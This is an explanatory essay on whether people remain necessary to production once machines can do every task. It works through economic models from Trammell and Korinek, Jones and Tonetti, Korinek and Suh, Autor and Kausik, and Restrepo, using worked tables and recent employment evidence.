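# Whether People Are Still Needed When Production Is Fully Automated

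## What it means for people to be necessary

Full automation means that machines can do every production task without human input. Economists have discussed the idea at least since 1960, when Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence (AI), predicted that AI would soon replace all human labour. Trammell and Korinek (2020) describe this as a failed prediction in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economic models, but the possibility is again under serious discussion. The leaders of the large technology companies now expect AI to outperform people at every economically useful task within five to ten years, according to the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) in *A World Without Work*. Whether production would still need people depends partly on what machines can do and partly on what "need" means.

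Some factories already run without production workers on the shop floor. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, says its smartphone plant in Changping, Beijing, does so around the clock (Business Today, *‘So much to learn from China!’*). People call such plants "dark factories" because machines do not need the lights on. The plants still depend on people elsewhere. *探访“黑灯工厂”*, by the Xinhua reporters 武 and 洪 (2026), describes an ore plant of the steelmaker Ansteel where robots and automatic equipment do the work while staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. Daniele Nadalin of the consultancy McKinsey, who visited a partly dark plant of the carmaker NIO, says that human work moves to system design, maintenance, programming, quality control and management (Infobae, *Robots de punta a punta, así funcionan las fábricas oscuras de autos*, 2026).

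Now suppose machines take over those jobs too. They design the phone, buy the parts, run and repair the line, find the customers and set the price. What would be lost if every person left the business? There are at least six possible answers, and each gives "necessary" a different meaning. The table pairs each meaning with a version of the phone factory in which only that meaning applies.

| People are necessary because | A factory where only this holds |
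|---|---|
| output is impossible without them | No machine can start the line. One person can start a line of any size, but without that person there are no phones. |
| growth stalls without them | Machines can repeat today's output for ever, but every increase takes more human engineering. |
| using them is cheaper than using machines | Machines can do every job, but their time is scarce, and people who pack boxes free some of it. If the packers leave, output dips and then goes on growing. |
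| customers want them | Some buyers pay extra for a phone that a person finished by hand. Without people that trade ends, and ordinary phones keep coming. |
| law or custom requires them | An engineer must sign for every batch, although machines check the phones better and more cheaply. A change in the law would end the need. |
| they decide what production is for | Machines do all the work, but the owners choose what the plant makes and for whom. If the owners leave, the line keeps running and no person has chosen its purpose. |

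People are usually needed in a job for several reasons at once. Airlines keep pilots because automatic systems cannot handle every emergency and because aviation law requires a crew, and better automation would remove only the first reason.

Distinguishing these meanings also resolves some apparent disagreements. Jones and Tonetti, who model automation and growth, find that the tasks left to slowly improving human workers constrain output even when fast-improving machines do most of the rest. The economist Anton Korinek, in the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, holds that an economy could run without people and even without human demand, "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". Both can be right, because Jones and Tonetti describe growth while some tasks still need people, and Korinek describes an economy where none do. Korinek adds that people do not want such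 an economy, which is an objection to its purpose and does not affect the claim about output.

### Factors, wages and shares

Economists usually divide the inputs to production, called factors, into labour, land and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). A factor's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. If a tenth worker raises a workshop's output from 90 phones a day to 95, that worker's marginal product is five phones a day. In a competitive market the wage settles at the value of those five phones, because a rival firm would outbid an employer who offered less.

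Production may need people even when one more person would add very little. Korinek explains in *The economics of transformative AI* that before the Industrial Revolution, land was useless unless people worked it, yet an additional person produced only about as much as they ate. Land was the scarce factor, and its owners held the power. With industrialization, machines multiplied faster than people, labour became scarce, and living standards in advanced countries rose to about twenty times their earlier level. On this account, people had always been indispensable, but they became valuable because their labour became scarce.

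The wage level also differs from the labour share, the fraction of total income that goes to people for their work. In the third quarter of 2026 labour's share of US output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Hourly pay after inflation was still 1.0% higher than a year earlier, but other incomes rose more.

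As machines multiply, wages and shares of income depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, and firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the idea with consumer goods. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because an extra left shoe is useless without a right one. Food and other goods are poor substitutes for each other, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarcer. Factory goods easily replaced handmade ones, so they took a larger share of spending as they became plentiful. A factor that becomes more plentiful ends up with a smaller share of income if the elasticity is below one, and a larger share if it is above one.

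A standard formula makes this exact. Leaving out technology, output Y from K machines and L workers is

Y = (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε,

where ε is the elasticity of substitution. When ε is exactly one, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a), where a is capital's share of income. The figures below apply it to 100 workers and a growing stock of machines, with a set at one half.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 machines | With 900 | With 9,900 | Labour share with 9,900 | Output if all workers leave |
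|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 90 | 99 | 99% | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 995 | 50% | 0 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | one unit per machine |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the hundred workers limit output to less than 100 no matter how many machines the firm adds, and nearly all the income goes to them. With an elasticity of one, output still requires people, but a fixed workforce no longer caps it. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, the firm can produce and increase output without any workers. Labour's share of income falls to 1% in this case, but each worker still earns one unit of output, the same as when there were only 100 machines.

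In a later version of their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at no more than one. Their central question is whether and when AI will make machines a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by themselves.

Economists use the task model to show who does what, which a single elasticity for the whole economy does not show. In this model, output comes from many tasks, and each task goes to people or to machines. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, use a smartphone as an example. Producing one involves designing it, making the chip, battery, screen and sensors, assembling them, controlling quality, managing inventory, and advertising, transporting and selling the phone. Craft workers, less skilled workers, people with computerised equipment, or robots could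 do the assembly. A robot and a person are perfect substitutes within one such task but imperfect substitutes across the economy, because they specialise in different tasks. The economy-wide elasticity therefore depends on how much people and machines differ in what they are good at and how far they compete for the same tasks.

### What machines can do and what they are worth using for

Trammell and Korinek define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines it as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work, including physical work that computers do by controlling machinery. The second definition suits a question about production better because it includes physical work. It also distinguishes this knowledge from compute, the number of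 computations that an economy's chips and data centres can perform in a given time, which Restrepo treats as a factor of production alongside labour.

An economy can have the technology to automate all work and still lack the compute to use it everywhere. Suppose that replicating a week of a night nurse's work took as much compute as designing a better battery. Even though machines could do the nursing, it might still make sense to leave it to people and use the compute for the battery. Full automation would then be feasible but would not have happened. Susskind gives a small-scale example from today, robots that fold laundry more productively than people do but cost so much that hiring a cleaner makes more sense.

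If machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages may eventually make them profitable without any breakthrough. In Trammell and Korinek's example, firms can invest in either equipment for workers or robots that replace them. As equipment per worker increases, workers become more productive and their wages rise, while the cost of a robot stays the same. If capital earns a third of income, about its historical share in developed countries, robots become profitable once the equipment per worker is worth more than half the cost of a robot that can do one worker's job. People can keep working past that point, but a worker and a robot are then interchangeable at the margin. In Restrepo's model, people also still earn a wage after machines have taken over everything that growth depends on.

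### Susskind's three limits

Susskind also asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. This premise is stronger than Restrepo's, which allows for tasks that machines can do only at enormous cost. Susskind still finds three limits on how much work machines would take over.

General-equilibrium limits arise because wages and the price of machine time adjust to each other across all markets. Suppose a machine can assemble 100 phones or pack 200 boxes in an hour, and a person can assemble one phone or pack 20 boxes. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up half a phone for each box it packs, while the person gives up only a twentieth of a phone. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in packing, which means giving up less of other output to do it. An hour of human packing frees six minutes of machine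 time, enough to assemble ten more phones, which would be lost if the person were idle. Susskind cautions that this gives people something useful to do but does not show that the pay would be enough to live on.

Preference limits arise where customers care who did the work as well as how it turned out. Susskind says the reasons can be aesthetic, such as a taste for hand-made furniture, or based on empathy, as when a dying person wants somebody to feel their suffering with them. People are also interested in human achievement. Chess grew more popular in the decades after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because people wanted to watch other people play. Tastes can change, though, and few patients would insist on a human doctor if machines became far better at diagnosis.

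Moral limits concern tasks that people believe a human ought to perform, whatever customers prefer. Criminal sentencing and the decision to fire a weapon are standard cases. Some defenders hold that only people are capable of moral judgement, and others that only a person can answer for the result. With a general AI system, the task widens to aligning the system's conduct with human values. Trammell and Korinek mention Korinek's related conjecture that people might stay in demand as the ultimate arbiters of those values. How well a moral limit would hold depends on its grounds. A sufficiently good machine would defeat the argument that human judges decide better, but no improvement in machines would weaken the argument that a person owes judgement to another person. Susskind nevertheless expects that very large gains would tempt even the purists.

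Susskind's general-equilibrium limit matches the meaning in which people are cheaper to use than machines, and his preference limit matches the one in which customers want people. His moral limit covers two of the six meanings, decisions about purpose and legal or customary requirement, but it fits the second only loosely. A law can reserve work for people merely to protect a profession, and a moral conviction that no law or custom backs will not stop a firm from automating. The scheme leaves out the other two meanings, that some output is impossible without people and that growth stalls without them, because it assumes that machines can do everything. Someone who thinks machines will never master plumbing is disputing that assumption, which the three limits do not address.

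### Working, directing and being paid

In *A World Without Work*, Susskind distinguishes four problems that would follow if there were no longer enough work for people: how to share income, how people could contribute to society, where they would find meaning, and what to do about the political power of the companies that build the technology. These problems involve separate questions about whether people work, whether they direct what machines do, and whether they receive an income.

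The answers to these questions can differ. In the phone factory, a highly autonomous AI system, one that does much without a person directing or watching it, could choose the products and hire people to pack them. Those people would be paid for their work but direct nothing. Or the owners might make every important decision and leave all the labour to machines. A small shareholder would still collect a dividend without working there or having any real say. People can get income from owning something scarce as well as from doing something useful. Before the Industrial Revolution, the lords who owned the land lived well, while the people who worked it, without whom there would have been no harvest, had little more than they needed to survive.

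## When one essential task still needs people

If machines take over nearly all work but one essential task still needs a person, workers can end up like pre-industrial landlords, owning the scarce factor of production.

Take an economy with two tasks, in which machines do one, people do the other, and every unit of output needs both. With K machines and L people, output is

Y = KL/(K + L).

With an elasticity of 0.5, the earlier production formula can describe a workshop that finishes each item before starting the next. The first step takes one machine a day, or nine machines a ninth of a day. The second step takes one person a day. With one machine, each item takes two days, so the workshop makes half an item a day. With 99 machines, the first step takes about a quarter of an hour, but output is still only 0.99 items a day because the person needs a full day for each item.

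The table keeps the workforce at one person and pays workers and machines their marginal products.

| Machines | Output | Wage | Income of all machines together | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |

Going from one machine to 99 nearly doubles output and nearly quadruples the wage. An extra machine now adds almost nothing to output, so the 99 machines together earn about a twenty-fifth of what the single machine earned. One machine that worked 99 times as fast would have the same effect. The worker keeps this advantage only until a machine can do the second task.

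### Baumol's cost disease

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this logic to a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They start from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity grows fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, take up more of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Benjamin Jones, one of the three, illustrates it with the price of corn in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). Machines have made harvesting so efficient that a pound of kernels costs about 10 cents at the farm gate. A pound of corn chips costs about $4, because people still do much of the work of moving, processing, packing and selling them.

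In the model of Aghion and colleagues, machines make the goods that firms have automated, people make the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between goods is below one. Two forces affect labour's share of income. Automating another good shifts income to the owners of machines. Building more machines makes automated goods cheaper, and since buyers do not want proportionally more of them, spending shifts back to what people make. In one case, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human work every year. The part of the economy that needs people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, yet labour still receives about two-thirds of all income in the long run. The economists chose that pace of automation for illustration, and they say too little is known about how automation proceeds to predict which force will be stronger.

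Benjamin Jones adds a condition, also present in the two-task table, that machines must be much better than people at the work they take over. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker takes the job without making the product much cheaper, and its owner collects a large share of what customers spend. Farm machinery met this condition. Agriculture once employed 80% to 90% of American workers and now employs less than 2%, while real income per worker has grown about 25-fold since the late 18th century. Computers have also met it, since they are everywhere but business spending on computer equipment and software has peaked at around 4% of US output.

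Displaced workers must also be able to reach the work that remains. English farm labourers who lost their winter threshing work to machines rioted in 1830, but areas with more alternative jobs had few riots or none.

Nobody knows which tasks would be the last to need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, another of the three economists, notes that computers used in research invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. People might also still be needed to check the machines' results.

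### How much the remaining tasks hold back

To quantify the argument, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, partly because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below one. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. We would expect that share to fall if cheap computing could not easily replace other inputs.

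Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of income, and nothing else changed. Output would grow by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε)),

where ε is the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti apply this to cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour income, or a third of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited productivity in all that work raises output by less than a fifth. The answer depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and the large ones of AI researchers to the weight that economists give such bottlenecks.

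Jones and Tonetti also estimate that, since 1950, machines in the United States have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had kept improving machines but never used them for new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stops raising output, because the other tasks hold it back.

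The weak point of this history is how the two economists measured automation. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines were doing in each decade, and its answers put the automated share at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation actually happened half as fast, the minimum gap between how quickly machines and people improved in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

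The model's long-run results depend on how many tasks still need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, labour eventually receives all income. The economy is rich by then, but its growth slows towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their tasks. If the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share of income settles at a little over a third. If machines eventually do every task, capital receives all income and growth explodes.

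### When wages keep rising and when they collapse

A task that only people can do can still pay poorly if workers who lose other tasks crowd into it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) works out when this happens. It ranks tasks by complexity, measured by the computation a machine needs to do them. Walking on two legs over rough ground, for example, takes far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet. Machines can do the tasks below a complexity threshold that rises over time, and the tasks above it still need people.

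If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some will always be too complex to automate. The brain's finite computing capacity suggests that there is a limit. If so, machines will eventually be able to do even the most complex tasks, and full automation will become possible.

Before that date, wages depend on how many machines there are. If Φ is the fraction of tasks that are automated, people earn more than machines only while K/L, the ratio of machines to people, is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Each automated task then has more machines than each human task has people. Once automation passes that point, the remaining human tasks can't usefully employ everyone, so some people work beside machines on automated tasks, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

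The figures below come from applying Korinek and Suh's output formula to one worker, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a machine that does as much of an automated task as a person does.

| Tasks automated | Machines per worker | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 80% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 90% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
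| 90% | 324 | 80.0 | 64.0 | 80% |

With four machines per worker, the wage rises at first as automation spreads, then falls back to its starting level while a fifth of all tasks still need people. With 324 machines per worker, the wage is 64 times its starting level even at 90% automation. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

They give exact conditions for the case in which complexity has no limit. Let a be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines become able to do each year, and let g be the long-run growth rate of an economy that machines could run alone, which depends on productivity and on how much people save. Wages behave in one of three ways:

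- If a is at most g(1 − ε), wages grow for ever at the rate a/(1 − ε). Faster automation raises wage growth.
- If a lies between g(1 − ε) and g, wages still grow for ever, at the rate (g − a)/ε. Faster automation now lowers wage growth.
- If a is above g, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there, and the labour share goes to zero.

In the paper's simulations, g is 18% and the elasticity is 0.5, so wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks a year and collapse when they take over more than 18%. Between those two speeds of automation, the paper's growth rates imply that wages keep rising but output rises faster, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. The paper instead states that this share tends to one.

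If task complexity has a limit, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after five. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years. In a third simulation, a burst of automation pushes wages down, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and wages recover once there are enough machines to make labour scarce again, around the ninth year. In the fourth simulation, which continues past trends, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and both output and wages grow at about 2%.

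Two extensions to the model have opposite effects on wages. The first adds a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, which limits how many machines the economy can usefully accumulate. When that resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the scenario that continues past trends, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines. The second automates research, which makes every input more productive and can raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two, so their results do not show which effect would be stronger.

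The basic model also assumes that any worker can do any human task. In a version with unequal skills, a shrinking group of workers can still do what machines cannot, and their earnings keep rising, while most people earn what a machine earns. An economy can then still need human work, but not from most people.

### Why pay can rise while labour's share falls

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share can go with higher pay, even though it looks like evidence that workers are losing out. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If automation cuts the share from 60% to 57%, the average wage still rises as long as output per worker grows by more than about 5.3%.

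Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. Automation raises wages until the labour share falls to that level and lowers them afterwards, the same pattern that Korinek and Suh find. Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is still above that level in the United States, Japan and ten European countries. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share, for instance from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by about 2.4%. The falling labour share would then account for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

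This calculation changes the labour share while holding the ratio of capital to labour fixed, so it estimates the effect of a little more automation with today's machines and workers. It no longer applies once the ratio changes, because the best labour share changes too, and it cannot be used to forecast an economy close to full automation. The estimate also depends on the unit used to measure capital. The equation contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would reduce that term by about seven and could reverse the result.

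Autor and Kausik also assume that the labour share falls because of technology or investment. They expect wages to fall as well if the cause is firms using market power to raise their profits. In the third quarter of 2026, the American labour share was at a record low and real pay was slightly higher, which fits their account, but one quarter of data is not enough to establish what caused either change.

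### What has happened to jobs so far

AI has already automated many tasks without ending many occupations. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that the United States is short of radiologists. The article draws on *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that somebody must perform together. Besides reading a scan, a radiologist compares it with the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is, explains the result and signs the report. Cheaper scan reading can make the person who does these other tasks more valuable,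 as in the two-task economy. An ageing population has also raised demand for scans, so the shortage alone doesn't confirm the theory.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month in the records of the payroll company ADP. Employment at ADP's client firms grew by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so the records show no general loss of jobs.

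Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people, and there is little sign that more are leaving. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to replace tasks than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge learned from books and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

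Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. They also caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records.

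Canadian findings are similarly mixed. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. It cannot separate the effects of AI from those of the recovery after the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, although workers leave or lose such jobs about as often as others do, and that young people may face higher risks. Business Data Lab (2026), a Canadian research group, also finds growing employment in several industries that have adopted AI quickly, alongside signs of weakness among young people.

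For France, the Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect because the data cover too short a period and firms still make only modest use of AI. Genre and Parpais analyse a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms and find that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. The firms expect it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. These French sources concern employment as a whole, so they neither confirm nor contradict the American finding about young workers.

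The American and Canadian results are compatible, since total employment can grow while beginners find it harder to get a first job. But we can learn little from them about full automation. Payroll records show that a firm still employs someone, but not whether that is because machines can't do the work, cost too much or aren't legally allowed to do it. Steady growth in jobs and pay would not rule out a later collapse either. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise before they fall. When Jones and Tonetti run their model at the historical pace of automation, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether some tasks always need people or machines eventually do them all.

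## When computers can do every task

In the two-task economy with 99 machines, the worker who does the one task that machines cannot do takes nearly all the income. Restrepo finds that once machines can do that task too, such workers still have work and earn a wage, but extra compute no longer raises that wage, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

### The model and its two premises

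For any one task, the amount of work done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the number of people doing the task, Q is the compute that firms devote to it, and α is the compute it takes to replace one person. If α for packing boxes is 5, ten packers and 20 units of compute together do the work of 14 people. An infinite α means that machines cannot do the task at all.

More work in any task raises output, but by less and less unless work in the other tasks grows too. Doubling the work in every task doubles output. The production formulas in the earlier tables all meet these conditions. Each person has a skill that covers one or more tasks.

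Restrepo then adds two premises. The first, AGI, is that α falls to a finite number for every task and settles at some level above zero. The second is that total compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. Restrepo takes this growth as given and does not model who pays for it. For physical tasks, "compute" also includes the energy the machines use. Where customers value human company, Restrepo assumes that enough extra compute can make up for its absence, so α is high but still finite.

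The results depend on a distinction between two kinds of work:

- Work is a *bottleneck* if, on every path along which output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or its marginal product also grows without limit.
- Work is *supplementary* if there is at least one path along which output grows without limit while both the amount of that work and its marginal product stay below some ceiling.

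Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, making decisions and keeping order. Supplementary work includes crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics. People would miss supplementary work if less of it were done, but the rest of the economy could keep growing. These lists are only illustrations, since the boundary between the two kinds of work depends on what people in the future want.

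The word "bottleneck" has caused some confusion. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Fradkin reports that economists discussing the paper at a conference used the word for a small step in today's production that still needs a person. In Restrepo's model, the word describes the task, regardless of who or what does it.

Benzell suggests that work is a bottleneck if its elasticity of substitution with automated work is one or less, and supplementary if the elasticity is above one. This does not match the formal definition. With an elasticity of 2, the marginal product of a fixed amount of human work rises with the square root of output, and so without limit, which makes the work a bottleneck. In the standard formula, only perfect substitutes count as supplementary.

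### From the premises to the wage

Once both premises hold, output can grow without limit. If firms divided their compute evenly among all tasks, doubling the compute would at least double the machines' work in every task, so output would grow at least in proportion to compute. The best division of compute would produce at least as much output as an even one.

Suppose that only people do one bottleneck task. The number of people is limited, so the amount of this work is limited too. By the definition of a bottleneck, its marginal product then grows without limit. Replacing one person takes a finite amount of compute, α units. Once algorithms have stopped improving, the value of an extra unit of compute in other uses does not rise as compute becomes more plentiful. Eventually, one more unit of the human task is worth more than everything α units of compute could produce elsewhere, so firms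 gain by moving compute into the task. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck task, so machines end up working in all of them, although people may work there as well.

Restrepo responds to the suggestion that people trading with machines might specialise completely, as a country can when it trades with a much larger one. He replies that the larger country still has to make both goods, because the smaller one cannot supply enough of either.

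When machines work in a task, a person who joins them frees α units of compute for other uses. People and compute then form a single pool. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where A is the output from one more unit of compute, Q is now total compute, and H is all the compute that people save. People save the most by doing whichever of their possible tasks has the highest α. Before AGI, output came from combining people with machines, so that each made the other more productive. Now their contributions simply add up.

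In a competitive market, a person who saves α units of compute earns a wage of A × α, the amount they add to output.

Supplementary work can stay human, but the limit on pay still applies to its workers. Suppose a unit of compute produces 0.25 units of output and replacing a musician for an evening takes 100 units of compute. A machine concert then uses compute that could have produced 25 units of output. If the audience values the concert at 2, that is too little to justify automating it, so the musician keeps the job and earns 2.

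Labour's share of income is at most H/(Q + H). H is fixed because the number of people and the highest α are fixed, but Q grows without limit, so the share tends to zero.

Output grows at the same rate as compute, with no need for any other technical progress. Restrepo also considers what happens if compute can do scientific research. Growth then rises to

g × (1 + 1/β),

where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, output grows by 15%. An explosion of growth would require an explosion of compute, which the model rules out by fixing g in advance.

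Research also changes the result for wages, because better technology makes everything in the pool more productive, including people. In the same example, wages grow by 5% a year forever. Restrepo's conclusion that wages stop following output is therefore too strong for this version of the model. Wages still grow with output, but more slowly, so the labour share still goes to zero.

### The two-task economy after full automation

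Suppose one worker and 99 units of compute can each do either task, and one unit of compute does as much work as one person in both. Firms divide the pool of 100 equally between the tasks, so output is 50 × 50/(50 + 50), or 25. The worker and each unit of compute add a quarter of a unit of output apiece.

| One worker with | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output if the worker leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
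| No machines | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 99 machines that can do only the first task | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99% | 0 |
| 99 units of compute that can do both tasks | 25 | 0.25 | 1% | 24.75 |

When machines can also do the second task, output rises about 25-fold and the wage falls by three-quarters. The title of Restrepo's paper, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to the last column. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working. In the fully automated two-task economy, output would fall by 1% if everyone stopped working.

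Restrepo nevertheless claims that average wages end up higher than before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers with a representative mix of skills moved to a zone without AGI, where they produced in the same way, and as much per head, as they did before AGI. The rest of the economy would lose what they currently add to its output, which equals their current wages. A competitive economy already arranges production in the best possible way, so this move cannot raise total output. Current wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

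The two-task economy is consistent with this proof but makes the claim less reassuring. The proof compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, the first row of the table, where the wage equals the final one. Today's economy, where machines already do many tasks, is more like the second row, and the proof does not rule out wages falling from there. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same objection in *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper. They find it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They also cite David Autor and Thompson's finding that wages have fallen when automation mainly took over workers' most expert tasks.

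Workers gain relative to the first row only if replacing a person takes more compute in some tasks than in others. Suppose it takes four units in the second task and still one in the first. The worker then specialises in the second task, where each person saves four units of compute. A unit of compute now adds a ninth of a unit of output, so the wage is four-ninths, or 0.44. That is well above the 0.25 that the worker could make alone, but less than half of 0.98.

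Some workers can lose pay even when the average wage rises. For example, two workers might each be able to do only one of the tasks. Without machines, they produce half a unit together and earn 0.25 each. After full automation, the first earns 0.11 and the second 0.44. Their combined wages rise from 0.50 to 0.56, as the proof implies, but the first worker's pay falls by more than half.

### Whether compute or algorithms arrive first

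Whether wages rise and then collapse depends on why machines have not yet taken over a task. There may be no algorithm for the task yet, or there may be one but compute is too scarce to be worth using on it. The table covers one worker who can do both tasks, where α is 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

| Units of compute | Wage if machines can do both tasks | Wage if machines can do only the first |
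|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 99 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

As compute grows to one unit, it gradually takes over the first task and the worker moves to the second. Between one and two units, the worker does only the second task, and the wage rises because compute makes that work more valuable. At two units, it becomes worthwhile to use compute in the second task as well. If an algorithm for that task exists, the wage stops rising. Otherwise, the wage keeps rising until the algorithm arrives, then immediately drops from 0.98 to 0.44.

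Restrepo proves a more general version for the case where all work is bottleneck work and more compute in some tasks raises the value of labour in others. If compute is always the limit, total wages rise smoothly, although people with a particular skill can lose pay for a time while machines take over one of their tasks. If algorithms are always the limit, wages jump, and the wage for each skill drops suddenly when machines learn the last task it covers. High pay for a task that machines cannot yet do may therefore be a poor guide to the task's long-run value, because part of that pay is a premium that disappears with the next discovery.

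There is some evidence that compute is scarce now. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. But that demand is for work AI can already do. Thompson and colleagues expect limited capabilities to hold back automation in some tasks and limited compute to hold it back in others.

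### How much compute it would take

Restrepo illustrates the vanishing labour share with estimates of computing power. The world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 (another passage starts the range at 10^15). In the long run, computers might reach 10^54. Restrepo concludes that computing power is already on its way to exceeding human brainpower by orders of magnitude.

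If a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, computers performing 10^21 have the capacity of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The world's roughly eight billion people would together have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. If machines learned every task tomorrow, people would still supply almost all of the combined computing capacity, and the labour share could approach zero only after enormous growth in compute.

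Restrepo's figure for the world's computers comes from a 2023 estimate and is now too low. *Largest AI Data Center* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's AI computing capacity on 31 March 2026 at the equivalent of 20.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion simple operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That makes a total of about 4 × 10^22 operations a second, forty times Restrepo's figure.

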